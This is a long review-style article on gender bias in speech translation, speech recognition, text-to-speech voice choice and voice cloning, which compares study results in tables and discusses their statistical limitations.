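German is the only language added so far. FBK already had a German text version of MuST-SHE, so Savoldi and colleagues extracted the matching audio from the TED videos, and two linguistics students corrected the alignment. German marks the speaker's gender mainly in nouns, such as "Journalist" and "Journalistin", and in the words that agree with them, which may be why the set has so few first-person sentences.

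*Streaming Speaker Change Detection and Gender Classification for Transducer-Based Multi-Talker Speech Translation* (2025) comes close to a test for Russian and Hindi. It describes a system that translates English into German, Spanish, Hindi, Italian and Russian and labels the speaker's gender. The labels were right 98.9% of the time for every target language. But the experiment scored only the labels, not the translated words, so a system that correctly labelled a speaker as a woman would be marked right even if it wrote "ya kupil", the masculine form of "I bought".

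There is work on Hindi and Arabic word forms in text. *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) uses human judges to assess whether a Hindi reader can still tell a person's gender when the English words state it, as they do in WinoST.

*Alexandria* (2026), a dataset of translations into Arabic dialects, also covers the gender of the person addressed, which Arabic marks. Native speakers check whether a translation fits a given pair of speaker and listener. When a man talks to a woman, for example, "you" should be "anti", not the masculine "anta". A spoken version of this test would need more than the speaker's voice, which gives no direct clue to the listener's gender.

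Other text tests cover more languages. *WMT24 Test Suite* (2024) uses dialogues translated into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic to test whether one person's gender affects the adjectives that describe the other. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) is a rare test that translates from a language other than English. Its 288 German sentences mark each person's gender grammatically, yet most of the translation systems tested were biased.

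More suitable speech is becoming available. *CVSS-X* (2026), a corpus for training speech-to-speech systems, pairs English recordings with synthetic speech in 28 languages, including Russian, Polish, Czech, Ukrainian, Hindi and Hebrew. It isn't a gender test, and one version defaults to a male voice. That version has one male and one female voice for each language, and uses the male voice for every speaker whose gender was recorded as male or "other" or was missing. As a result, 81.4% of its translated speech is in a male voice, including translations of women who left the gender field blank.

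## Whether women's speech is translated less accurately overall

Apart from errors in gender forms, women's speech could be translated less accurately if a system mishears women more often than men. It would then get all sorts of words wrong for them, including names, numbers and verbs. The two faults are easy to confuse because both would lower the average score of women's translations. Systems wrongly choose masculine forms for women in nearly every test that looks for the error, but whether they also translate women's speech less accurately overall depends on the system, the language and the recordings.

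### COMET scores for women and men

Fucci and colleagues ran three systems on first-person sentences from MuST-SHE and also scored general translation quality separately for women and men. They used a version of COMET that compares each output with a human translation.

| System | Target language | Women | Men | Men's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T | Spanish | 80.8 | 81.7 | 0.9 |
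| SeamlessM4T | French | 78.3 | 79.5 | 1.2 |
| SeamlessM4T | Italian | 79.4 | 82.5 | 3.1 |
| ZeroSwot | Spanish | 85.6 | 83.6 | −2.0 |
| ZeroSwot | French | 83.0 | 82.2 | −0.8 |
| ZeroSwot | Italian | 84.6 | 84.7 | 0.1 |
| TED-trained direct system | Spanish | 77.0 | 75.6 | −1.4 |
| TED-trained direct system | French | 71.8 | 73.7 | 1.9 |
| TED-trained direct system | Italian | 74.6 | 76.0 | 1.5 |

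Translations of men's speech scored higher in six of the nine comparisons, and translations of women's speech in three. Averaged over the languages, men led by 1.7 points in SeamlessM4T and 0.7 in the TED-trained system, while women led by 0.9 in ZeroSwot. These differences are small compared with the 9-point gap between the best and worst systems. On gender accuracy, however, the same translations scored higher for men in all nine comparisons.

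The women and men in this test said different things, so a gap in COMET could mean that one group's sentences were harder to translate. But harder sentences, or a general difficulty with women's voices, would shift the gap in the same direction for all three systems, because they translated the same recordings. The direction is not the same for all three, so at least part of the gap must come from the systems themselves.

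Wrong gender forms probably contribute to the difference in COMET scores. The human translations have the right forms, so a wrong one presumably lowers the score a little. SeamlessM4T, which used the wrong form for most of women's words, also shows the largest COMET lead for men. Its gap in gender accuracy is 52 points wider than ZeroSwot's, and its COMET gap is 2.6 points more favourable to men. But the TED-trained system doesn't fit the pattern, because it has the smallest gap in gender accuracy and men still lead slightly in COMET. Three systems are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

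Microsoft's retraining experiment is better evidence that gender forms affect overall scores, because correcting the forms raised BLEU for women's speech and barely changed it for men's. Some of the apparently worse translation of women's speech may therefore be due to systems defaulting to masculine forms, an error that is counted both as gender bias and in the overall score.

Another way to test the claim is to change whose voices a system learns from. Researchers working on French did this in 2022 with wav2vec 2.0, a speech encoder that learns from recordings without transcripts. They trained some encoders on speech from one sex only and others on a balanced mix, then used them for speech recognition and speech translation. When they went on to train the whole recogniser, the one-sex encoders gave worse recognition overall. When they used the encoders only to turn speech into vectors,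 the balanced version was not always the best.

The relative difference between the female and male test sets hardly depended on which encoder the researchers used. They call this measure crude. Still, if women's speech were translated less accurately because encoders had been trained on too few female speakers, an encoder trained only on male speakers should have widened the gap noticeably.

### YouTube captions and the follow-up

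Much of the belief that machines process women's speech less accurately comes from speech recognition, the first step of a cascade. If the recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the translation program cannot detect the mistake. Researchers measure such errors by word error rate (WER), the share of words a recogniser gets wrong, counting substitutions, omissions and insertions.

In 2016 the linguist Rachael Tatman checked about 1,500 words of automatic captions from 50 YouTube videos. According to the Eticas Foundation, a nonprofit, she found that YouTube captioned 47% of words correctly for the average woman and 60% for the average man. In a reply that the news site The Daily Dot printed, Google objected that the sample was small and cited a 2015 paper by its own researchers, in which their recogniser had a 10% lower word error rate for women.

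In a later, more careful study, *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, Tatman (2017) collected "accent tag" videos, in which people say where they are from and read a list of words aloud. She took eight men and eight women from each of five regions (California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland) and checked the captions by hand. The WER was significantly higher for women (p < 0.01). The difference was widest in New Zealand and New England, and the WER was not reliably lower for women in any region.

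The task was unusually hard. The 62 words on the list were chosen because people pronounce them differently ("caramel", "lawyer", "pecan"). A recogniser normally uses neighbouring words to identify an unclear one, which isn't possible with a word list. Each speaker also contributed only one recording, so a difference in microphones or loudness between the men and the women would look like a difference in voices.

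Tatman tested pitch as an explanation. She recorded one American woman reading the list, shifted the pitch up and down in steps of 20 hertz to a maximum of 60, and uploaded all seven versions. YouTube made 9 errors in 434 words, and pitch had no significant effect. The paper gives the word error rate as .002, but 9 out of 434 is .02. With so few errors, the test was unlikely to detect an effect of pitch. It does show that YouTube could transcribe a woman's clear, careful speech with few errors, even on this list.

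Loudness, recording equipment and transmission remain possible causes. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's. If so, a recogniser with no bias of its own could still be less accurate for women over the phone.

The gender gap did not replicate in a study Tatman co-wrote the same year. In *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, Tatman and Kasten (2017) tested Microsoft's Bing Speech and YouTube's captions on speakers of four American dialects. Neither system had a reliably different WER for men and women. YouTube's error rate did differ by dialect and by race, and was lowest for General American and white speakers.

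The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The second had no speakers from New Zealand, where the first found one of its widest gaps, and the lack of a statistically reliable difference doesn't rule one out. But if the gap disappears with other speakers on the same service, the first study is weak evidence for a general claim about women's voices.

Later evidence points the other way. In 2024, researchers ran 194 hours of English TED talks by 846 speakers through seven services, including YouTube, Zoom and Google Meet, and found higher error rates for men and for non-native speakers. The recordings were prepared talks rather than word lists, with ten times as many speakers as the accent videos.

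### Recognisers that did better with women

Researchers had found an advantage for women long before the YouTube studies. Adda-Decker and Lamel (2005), in *Do speech recognizers prefer female speakers?*, examined 20 hours of American English and French from prepared broadcasts and spontaneous telephone calls. The word error rate was consistently lower for women, by 0.7 to 7% depending on the condition.

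Differences in how men and women talk may explain the advantage for women. Across 4,000 hours of training recordings, women kept closer to standard pronunciations, while men filled more pauses with sounds like "um" and repeated themselves more. If these habits are the cause, the advantage could shrink or vanish when everyone reads the same text aloud.

A later study of French broadcasts found the opposite. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019), in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, analysed four collections of French radio and television widely used to train speech recognisers. Women were fewer, spoke less often, and were rarer still among the anchors. Recognition was worse for women overall, but this difference could disappear among people used to speaking in the media if there was enough data. The gap between women and men in such a collection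 may therefore partly reflect differences between guests and presenters.

A speech recogniser can be more accurate for women even when it was trained on fewer women than men. VentureBeat's *Study finds that even the best speech recognition systems exhibit bias* reports on a Dutch recogniser that was trained on speech from 1,185 women and 1,678 men and recognised women more reliably in every speaking style.

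### Two recognisers in nineteen languages

Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, ran a much broader comparison, testing OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T on 19 languages from eight families. The recordings came from Common Voice and Fleurs, in which people read sentences aloud, and from VoxPopuli, which contains European Parliament speeches and covers 11 of the 19 languages.

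The table shows women's error rate minus men's, in points, averaged over languages. A positive figure means the system did better with men. The figure after ± shows how much the gap varied.

| Dataset | Languages in the average | Whisper | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 19 | 1.1 ± 5.3 | 1.1 ± 3.3 |
| Fleurs | 9 | −1.0 ± 1.9 | −0.8 ± 0.7 |
| VoxPopuli | 11 | −0.1 ± 2.2 | −0.3 ± 2.2 |

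Both systems did slightly better with men on Common Voice and slightly better with women on the other two datasets. In most cases the gap varied across languages by more than its average size, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular language. The two systems often had different gaps in the same language, except on the parliamentary speeches, where they mostly agreed.

Attanasio and colleagues report that the gaps are statistically significant, but their test compared women's and men's average error rates across 1,000 random samples drawn from the same recordings. With that many samples, even a trivial difference becomes significant, and the test doesn't show whether the gap would persist with new speakers. This limitation matters most for Fleurs, which has very few voices per language. Fleurs doesn't identify its speakers, so the researchers used software to estimate their number,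 and for German it found four men and four women.

They then looked for causes. Pitch, loudness and speaking rate differed between women and men in most languages, but these differences seldom corresponded to the gaps in recognition. For SeamlessM4T, the correlation between speaking rate and the gap reversed between datasets, from 0.62 on Fleurs to −0.51 on Common Voice. On average, acoustic features explained 3% of the variation in error rate between individual sentences, and features of the wording explained 9%.

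The only clue came from Whisper's internal vectors. The researchers trained probes to tell women from men using the vectors for Common Voice recordings. In languages where the probes did this more easily, women's disadvantage was smaller or turned into an advantage (a correlation of −0.65 across the 19 languages). This fits the pattern in translation, where systems that keep gender information work better for women, but it is only a correlation, and recognising speech does not obviously require information about the speaker's gender. The imbalance in the training data may be the real cause, but neither OpenAI nor Meta has published the gender make-up of that data.

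Attanasio and colleagues also used Common Voice to compare men with speakers who had chosen neither "male" nor "female", in five languages. Error rates were higher for the second group in seven of the ten comparisons, by as much as 53% for SeamlessM4T in Catalan. The researchers call the result exploratory because there were only 8 to 86 recordings per language.

### Changing the share of women in the training data

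If the errors come from having too few women's voices in the training data, adding more should reduce them. ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small scale in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*. They started with the small version of Whisper, which had a word error rate of 11.7% for women and 9.1% for men on a noisy part of LibriSpeech. They then trained it further on 11 equally sized sets of audiobook chapters, in which the share read by women ranged from 0 to 100%.

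| Share of women in the further training | WER for women | WER for men |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| 40% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| 60% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

Retraining on men's voices alone cut women's WER by more than three points and closed nearly all of the gap with men. Fixing the original model's problem with these women didn't require more female voices, and further training on audiobooks may have been enough. Women had the lower WER in nine of the 11 retrained models.

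ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that the best balance of accuracy and fairness lies at around 60 to 70% women, which seems too precise for the data. Between 70% and 80%, the WER rises by about two points for both sexes, more than the difference between women and men in any of the retrained models. The test set has only 17 women and 16 men, and each set of chapters contains different readers, so much of the variation in the table may be chance. An earlier experiment with LibriSpeech also found that the proportion of women in the training data made little difference, but the choice of individual speakers did.

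Each sex did about one point better when the model trained only on voices of that sex than when it trained only on the other's, a modest effect in the expected direction. *Don't speak too fast* (2021) reports something similar for encoders that learn without transcripts. Balanced data generally worked best, and on some tasks, such as identifying speakers, accuracy for women dropped quickly as the share of men rose, and vice versa. But a small amount of speech from the missing sex was enough for an encoder to match or even beat those trained on balanced data.

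### What an average score can hide

Two groups with similar average error rates can still get unequal service. Attanasio and colleagues show this with Whisper's transcripts of Arabic and Dutch recordings from Fleurs. If a transcript were useless once its word error rate exceeded 20%, women and men would get useless transcripts equally often in Dutch, but in Arabic 40% of women's transcripts would be useless, compared with half of men's. The Arabic difference disappears at a limit of around 40%, so whether there is a gap depends on how many errors a user can tolerate.

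The same relative gap can also be a small or large absolute gap. If women's word error rate is 10% higher than men's, that means 0.2 extra errors per hundred words when men's rate is 2%, and two extra errors when it is 20%.

A further problem is that the usual translation metrics, including COMETKiwi, barely respond to gender forms, and metrics that also receive the recording do no better. To find out why, Züfle and colleagues replaced each source with an unrelated one and measured how far the metrics' agreement with human ratings fell. COMETKiwi's agreement fell by 25 points, from 35. For two of their own metrics, which compare the translation with the recording alone, agreement fell by only 2 to 3 points, from about 18 and 20. The scores from these two metrics evidently depended mostly on the translation itself and little on what the speaker had said.

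Some of these metrics encoded the speaker's gender. A probe could easily recover it from the vectors of the Whisper-based metric and of Qwen2.5-Omni, the speech LLM tested as a judge, but neither used it when scoring. Züfle and colleagues advise against using any of the metrics they tested to judge gender agreement.

A system that gets most of women's gender forms wrong, as SeamlessM4T does, can therefore still have similar average COMET scores for women and men. Metrics like COMETKiwi need a transcript of the original speech, and testers who lack a human one use a speech recogniser's. In the experiments of Züfle and colleagues, this lowered COMETKiwi's agreement with human ratings by 6 points. If the recogniser mishears one sex more often, the scores for that sex also become less reliable, so recognition errors could create or hide a gap between women's and men's scores.

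Human ratings would avoid most of this. Züfle and colleagues used a set of about 5,560 rated segments from four systems translating English conference talks into German and Chinese. Splitting those ratings by the speaker's gender would directly test whether women's speech is translated less accurately overall. The Chinese ratings would be especially useful because Chinese has no masculine or feminine endings, so a lower rating for women could not come from a wrong ending, such as Italian "nato" in place of "nata".

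## Which voice a speech synthesiser gives to a text

The tests so far all began with a recording of someone speaking. Two studies from 2025 instead looked for gender stereotypes in the voices that text-to-speech systems supply when the user hasn't specified one. Puhach and colleagues found no systematic bias in Bark, but Kuan and Lee's *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models* found strong stereotypes in Parler-TTS, another family of synthesisers.

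### A choice that a text model can avoid

A speech synthesiser that reads out "I work as a nurse" has to use some voice, and most listeners will hear it as a man's or a woman's. A text model that writes about a nurse can leave the nurse's gender open by writing "they" or repeating "the nurse", and testers have to infer its associations indirectly, for instance from the pronouns it prefers. Puhach and colleagues therefore regard the choice of voice as an unusually explicit sign of what a model associates with a text.

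A single recording can't show bias, because a nurse can be a man or a woman. Bias would show up as a proportion of women's voices that changes with the occupation. Lin and colleagues propose this as a fairness rule, under which the voice a system assigns should not depend on cues such as gender-typed job terms. A system that read everything in a man's voice would satisfy the rule, as would the fixed-voice models that Liu and colleagues tested.

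### Bark and the mechanic

Puhach and colleagues prepared two sets of English sentences. The first covers 26 occupations and is taken from the same source as the WinoST sentences, but rewritten in the first person, as in "I work as a developer. I argued with the designer". The second uses 60 words from a map of word associations that runs from "gentleman" to "lady", half from each side. ChatGPT put each word into the same template, in which the speaker says, for example, "I am a provider" and adds that this defines their approach to life. The template makes more sense with "housewife" than with "seashell" or "hips".

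Bark generated ten recordings of each sentence with no voice specified. A classifier labelled each voice as male or female, and the researchers also listened to recordings to check the labels. For comparison, they added first names to the occupation sentences ("My name is David"). The table gives the share of recordings in a woman's voice, calculated from the paper's recall figures.

| Cue in the spoken text | Feminine cue | Masculine cue | Difference in points |
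|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 80% | 11% | 69 |
| Word with a gendered association | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Occupation | 60% | 62% | −2 |

The researchers then ran a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the sentences by their share of women's voices and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. It found no significant difference for occupations (p = 1.0) but a significant one for the associated words (p = 0.007), so "no systematic bias" describes the occupations better than the words. Puhach and colleagues point to the large overlap between the two groups of words, and to words like "guy" and "housewife", whose meaning includes a gender. But they do regard Bark's repeated use of women's voices for "fussy" and "prissy" as bias.

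They also looked for individual words that leaned one way, meaning that at least 70% of the recordings had the same gender. Nine of the 26 occupations did. In a second run, seven still leaned the same way:

- "mechanic" towards men's voices;
- "hairdresser", "librarian" and "teacher" towards women's voices;
- "analyst", "CEO" and "cook" also towards women's voices, against the stereotype.

Most of these leanings could be due to chance. If Bark used a woman's voice 60% of the time whatever the occupation, about 11 of the 26 occupations would appear to lean with ten attempts per sentence, and about four would lean towards women in both runs. With Bark, nine appeared to lean, and six leaned towards women in both runs. Only "mechanic" stands out, because it leaned towards men in both runs, but at least one of 26 occupations would do so by chance in about one experiment out of 13.

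Ten attempts are also too few to detect a weak stereotype. The comparison between masculine and feminine occupations has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could have missed a real gap of ten points.

It is also hard to decide what share of women's voices counts as neutral. Puhach and colleagues had Bark read ten texts with no gendered content, mostly Wikipedia abstracts, and most of these came out in a woman's voice no more than 30% of the time. The occupation sentences came out in a woman's voice about 60% of the time, whether the occupation was stereotypically male or female. Something other than the occupation, perhaps the chatty first-person style, apparently made Bark use women's voices more often. Puhach and colleagues set the neutral point at about 45%, using a regression on the sentences with names and one of the neutral texts.

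The same regression helped the researchers locate where Bark picks up gender. Bark turns the text into "semantic" units, then coarse sound units, then fine ones. A preset voice normally influences all three steps. When the researchers left it out of the first step, a name's gender shifted the probability of a woman's voice by about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 when the preset influenced all three. So Bark does infer gender from text in the first step, even though occupations seem to have little effect on the resulting voice.

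### "Act like a nurse"

Parler-TTS takes a text to speak and a description of how to speak it. Kuan and Lee kept the spoken text neutral ("Have you seen my glasses?") and put the occupation in the description, using phrasings such as "Act like a nurse" and "Take on the role of a nurse". They tested 109 occupations. For each one, they combined five phrasings with ten spoken sentences and made ten recordings of each combination, which gave 500 recordings per occupation, fifty times as many as in the Bark test. A classifier labelled the voices, and in a check it matched the majority of three listeners on 391 of 400 recordings.

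A synthesiser may favour one gender even when no occupation is mentioned, so Kuan and Lee compared each occupation with three reference conditions: no description, general descriptions such as "Act like a person", and ten sentences about nature that describe no speaker. They used a chi-square test to check whether the split between men's and women's voices differed from the reference by more than chance would explain. The table shows the share of women's voices for some of the descriptions.

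| Description | Large v1 | Mini v1 | Mini v0.1 | Mini Expresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Nature sentences (average) | 79% | 83% | 18% | 64% |
| Midwife | 99% | 99% | 87% | 100% |
| Nurse | 99% | 99% | 76% | 97% |
| Mechanic | 59% | 52% | 9% | 40% |
| Fisherman | 10% | 50% | 15% | 39% |
| Electrician | 63% | 89% | 10% | 32% |
| Sheriff | 99% | 97% | 74% | 96% |

"Nurse" and "midwife" raised the share of women's voices in all four models, relative to all three references. Results for stereotypically male occupations are less consistent. Kuan and Lee list "electrician" among the occupations that consistently lean towards men, but in Mini v1 it produced more women's voices than any of the three references. In Mini Expresso, "mechanic" leans towards men compared with the nature sentences but towards women compared with no description. "Sheriff", which does not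 appear in the paper's main table, produced nearly as many women's voices as "nurse". In both v1 models, "manicurist" produced fewer women's voices than no description.

The results for the reference sentences vary widely. Large v1 used a woman's voice 37% of the time for a sentence about the sun setting behind mountains, and 97% of the time for one about clouds parting at sunset. Neither sentence has anything to do with gender, so a 20-point shift for a single occupation is not good evidence of a stereotype, even if it is statistically significant. The results for nurses and midwives are much more convincing, because the shifts are large in the models that otherwise favour men's voices.

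The proportion of men's and women's speech in the training data doesn't determine the default voice. Women account for about 44% of the hours of training speech for both the v1 models and Mini v0.1, yet without a description the v1 models mostly produce women's voices and Mini v0.1 mostly men's.

Kuan and Lee also tried to remove the stereotypes by adding a phrase to the description. The phrase "Paying attention to diversity" helped somewhat in the two v1 models but often made things worse in Mini v0.1. "Recognizing that this occupation can be male or female" made many male-leaning occupations lean female. No phrase worked in all four models.

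### Other synthesisers in 2026

The closest thing to a replication comes from the same university and shares an author, Lee. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Binding Effect*, gave occupations, personality traits and levels of social status to four synthesisers that follow written descriptions. They made 100 recordings per description, using gender-neutral spoken text. The results for two occupations illustrate how much the systems differ.

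| System | Women's voices, "midwife" | Women's voices, "electrician" |
|---|---|---|
| PromptTTS++ | 100% | 0% |
| Parler-TTS Mini | 97% | 63% |
| Parler-TTS Large | 97% | 86% |
| VoxInstruct | 80% | 67% |

The stereotype appears in all four synthesisers, but it is total in PromptTTS++ and weak in VoxInstruct. The figure for "electrician" in Parler-TTS Large is 23 points higher than Kuan and Lee's, although the figure for "midwife" is almost the same. The two studies worded their descriptions differently, which may be enough to explain the difference.

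Chen and colleagues then combined cues. In PromptTTS++, "nurse" alone gave a woman's voice 99% of the time, but a high-status, reckless nurse got one only 17% of the time. To measure such effects, they converted each probability P of a woman's voice into log-odds, L = ln(P / (1 − P)), and computed

interaction = L(both cues) − L(first cue) − L(second cue)

An interaction of zero means that the effects of the two cues add up. The interactions were close to zero in VoxInstruct. In PromptTTS++ they were often large, so testing a single word, such as "nurse" in "Act like a nurse", may not predict the effect of a fuller description.

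The researchers trace the bias mainly to the text encoder, the pretrained language model that turns the description into vectors. They measured whether each encoder places occupation words nearer to feminine or to masculine words. This explanation fits PromptTTS++ well, since its encoder scored 1.67 for the female-leaning occupations and −1.71 for the male-leaning ones, where positive means feminine. It doesn't fit Parler-TTS, whose encoder scored the male-leaning occupations as more feminine than the female-leaning ones (4.16 against 1.65), the reverse of the order in the voices Parler-TTS produced.

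A commercial product shows a different pattern. In *The Sound of Silencing*, Ross, Markl and colleagues (2026) prompted ElevenLabs' Voice Design tool for "a voice that sounds" competent, kind and so on, generating three voices for each of ten adjectives. Sixty listeners from the US and Canada judged the voices' gender, because the researchers object to automatic classifiers that reduce gender to two categories. Most listeners heard 26 of the 30 voices as men's, including all 15 for adjectives of status, such as "professional" and "intelligent". The other four, heard as women's, were all three "kind" voices and one "friendly" voice.

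The tool's preference for men's voices is clear, but the link between women and kindness rests on three recordings. Four women's voices among 30 would all fall on the same side of the status divide by chance about one time in ten. The test also had no neutral prompt for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the adjectives from the tool's default.

Models that generate any kind of sound from a text description have a similar problem. *Investigating Gender Bias in Text-to-Audio Generation Models* (Mohsin, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested AudioGen, AudioLDM and Stable Audio and found that their output frequently followed gender stereotypes.

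### The model, the cue or the test

The smaller test of Bark doesn't explain why it looks less biased than Parler-TTS. In Parler-TTS Mini v0.1, the shares of women's voices for "nurse" and "mechanic" were 67 percentage points apart. Ten attempts per sentence would have been enough to show an occupational effect that strong in Bark, but could have missed weaker stereotypes.

The difference in cues is a more plausible reason. Parler-TTS uses instructions about the speaker, such as "Act like a nurse", to form the voice, whereas the occupation in "I work as a nurse" is just part of the text that Bark reads aloud. But a strong cue in the spoken text can also have a large effect, as Bark's response to first names shows.

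The gap between "midwife" and "electrician" also varied by model, from 11 points to 100 among the systems that Chen and colleagues tested with the same kinds of description. Bark could therefore have weak occupational associations, or it could have stronger ones that would appear only in response to a description of the speaker, which Bark doesn't accept.

Researchers could help to separate the two explanations by leaving Parler-TTS's description empty and having it read Bark's occupation sentences, which would change the cue but not the model. Neither team did this. Until someone does, the evidence for occupational stereotypes is strong for voices chosen from a description and weak for voices chosen from the text itself. Lin and colleagues' survey lists both studies under "speaker assignment bias", which makes this difference easy to miss.

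No published study seems to have repeated the Bark experiment on a newer synthesiser or in another language. Puhach and colleagues tested only English and suggest trying Polish and Russian, which Bark also supports. Those languages would need different sentences. A man's voice reading a feminine past-tense form such as the Russian "ya kupila" ("I bought") would be a mistake, so only sentences without such forms could reveal a stereotype.

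## Whether voice cloning works equally well for men and women

Unlike Bark, a synthesiser that copies a voice from a recording doesn't have to choose between a man's and a woman's voice, but it could still copy one sex's voices less well than the other's. In the cloning benchmark *RVCBench*, men's voices scored better on acoustic distance and women's on naturalness, though the scoring tools may account for part of both differences.

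### From a short sample to a score

Most current systems are "zero-shot", meaning they copy a speaker's voice from a few seconds of audio without further training on that person. Some systems condense this sample into a vector that describes the voice and generate speech to match it. Others treat the sample as the beginning of a recording and continue it by speaking the new text. In *RVCBench*, clones got much closer to the original voice as the sample lengthened to about 8–12 seconds, and improved only slightly after that.

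Researchers usually report three scores:

- Speaker similarity (SIM) comes from a network trained to tell speakers apart. It turns the clone and a real recording into vectors a and b, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them: SIM = a·b / (|a| |b|). A higher score means a closer match.
- The mean opinion score (MOS) rates how natural the speech sounds. Large tests rarely use human listeners for this and rely on a model that predicts their ratings. RVCBench uses one called UTMOS.
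- The word error rate (WER) compares a recogniser's transcript of the clone with the text the system was given, so the recogniser's own mistakes raise it too.

SIM values are hard to interpret without reference points. CosyVoice, one of the better models, averaged 0.58 on the recordings used for the gender comparison, and the network accepted nearly all its clones as the same speaker. StyleTTS2 averaged 0.24, and the network accepted 43% of its clones.

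### Nineteen models compared

The gender comparison uses VCTK, a collection of English speech in many accents. *RVCBench* includes 22 women and 18 men from it, with 12 accents among them and 100 sentences per speaker. Each model received one recording of a speaker and had to say a sentence that the same person had read in another recording, so that the clone could be compared with the speaker's own reading. The table covers 19 of the 22 models, leaving out XTTS, IndexTTS and ZipVoice. In each pair of figures, the women's comes first.

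| Model | SIM (women / men) | MOS (women / men) | WER (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FishSpeech | 0.43 / 0.43 | 4.30 / 4.23 | 3% / 3% |
| Fish Audio S2 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 4.30 / 4.23 | 1% / 1% |
| OZSpeech | 0.27 / 0.24 | 3.16 / 3.29 | 2% / 2% |
| StyleTTS2 | 0.27 / 0.19 | 4.33 / 4.31 | 1% / 1% |
| Spark-TTS | 0.54 / 0.52 | 3.93 / 3.84 | 22% / 22% |
| MOSS-TTSD v0.7 | 0.45 / 0.43 | 4.00 / 3.88 | 16% / 26% |
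| MOSS-TTS v1.5 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 4.29 / 4.18 | 1% / 2% |
| dots.tts | 0.57 / 0.56 | 4.14 / 4.05 | 2% / 3% |
| Higgs | 0.52 / 0.51 | 4.21 / 4.10 | 20% / 18% |
| Higgs TTS 3 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 4.08 / 4.04 | 1% / 1% |
| CosyVoice | 0.59 / 0.58 | 4.26 / 4.16 | 2% / 2% |
| GLM-TTS | 0.58 / 0.57 | 4.05 / 3.96 | 2% / 2% |
| VibeVoice | 0.44 / 0.43 | 3.98 / 3.91 | 6% / 6% |
| MGM-Omni | 0.47 / 0.42 | 3.86 / 3.64 | 20% / 28% |
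| PlayDiffusion | 0.42 / 0.43 | 4.19 / 4.19 | 1% / 1% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.62 / 0.62 | 4.34 / 4.26 | 1% / 2% |
| F5-TTS | 0.53 / 0.55 | 4.12 / 4.06 | 2% / 3% |
| MaskGCT | 0.55 / 0.56 | 3.91 / 3.87 | 2% / 2% |
| OpenVoice | 0.36 / 0.43 | 4.29 / 4.19 | 2% / 2% |

The benchmark has two further scores. One is mel-cepstral distortion, the acoustic distance, where lower is better. The other, emotion consistency, is the share of clips in which emotion-recognition software gives the clone and the real recording the same label. Counting the models that did better with each sex gives this picture:

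| Score | Better with women | Better with men | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker similarity | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| MOS | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Word error rate | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Mel-cepstral distortion | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| Emotion consistency | 1 | 18 | 0 |

Similarity was higher for women in 12 of the 19 models and for men in 4, but most of these differences are 0.01, and the gap is 0.02 or less in 15 models. Only the 0.08 gap in StyleTTS2 is well beyond chance variation between speakers, and this model made the poorest copies of both sexes. The second-largest gap, 0.07 in OpenVoice, favours men. The four models that copied men more closely all generate speech by diffusion or similar methods rather than as a language model does, but three other models in that family copied women more closely.

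Word error rates are mostly tied between men and women. The two large gaps are in MOSS-TTSD and MGM-Omni, which got fewer words wrong for women's voices but many wrong for both sexes.

Each of the other three scores favors the same gender in almost every model. Women's clones score 0.07 points higher on MOS, averaged over the 19 models. Men's clones have the same emotion label as the original 82% of the time, compared with 72% for women's. This is the widest consistent gap in the benchmark, but when the researchers discuss gender, they mention only the gap in acoustic distance.

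The models all copied the same 40 people, so agreement among 17 or 18 of the 19 is weaker evidence than it might seem. If these 22 women happened to have voices that are acoustically hard to match, every model would do worse on them. The scoring tools could also respond differently to men's and women's voices. Two real recordings of one woman might have a higher mel-cepstral distortion between them than two of one man, and the emotion software might give nearly all men reading plain sentences the same label, which would make matches easy. Scoring pairs of real recordings of each person in the same way would separate the effect of cloning from the effects of the voices and the tools.

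The result has also not been replicated on other speakers, although the data exist. RVCBench includes clones of 20 women and 20 men from English audiobooks, and of 28 women and 12 men speaking Mandarin, but its gender comparison uses only VCTK.

### Whether similarity scores are fair to both sexes

A similarity score is useful only if it agrees with what people hear. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners, who heard two recordings at a time and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The voices belonged to 50 female and 50 male American celebrities. Some recordings were real, some were clones made with Cartesia's commercial system Sonic 3, and most were morphs, which blend the cloned voices of two people.

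In 41% of the answers about a celebrity and their clone, listeners thought they were hearing two different people. Cloning doesn't explain all of these errors, because listeners made the same mistake in 31% of the answers about two real recordings of one person. People's voices vary from one occasion to another, and unfamiliar voices are hard to match.

Tang and Groh then checked how well similarity scores from 11 speech models predicted the share of listeners who answered "same". Scores from ECAPA-TDNN, the network that RVCBench uses, had a correlation of 0.65 with the listeners' answers, close to the best result of 0.66. For ten of the 11 models, the correlations for female and male speakers differed by at most 0.014. Whisper's correlation was 0.12 lower for women. Its scores predicted listeners' answers poorly for both men and women (0.23 overall), but this hardly affects cloning tests,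 which use Whisper only to transcribe.

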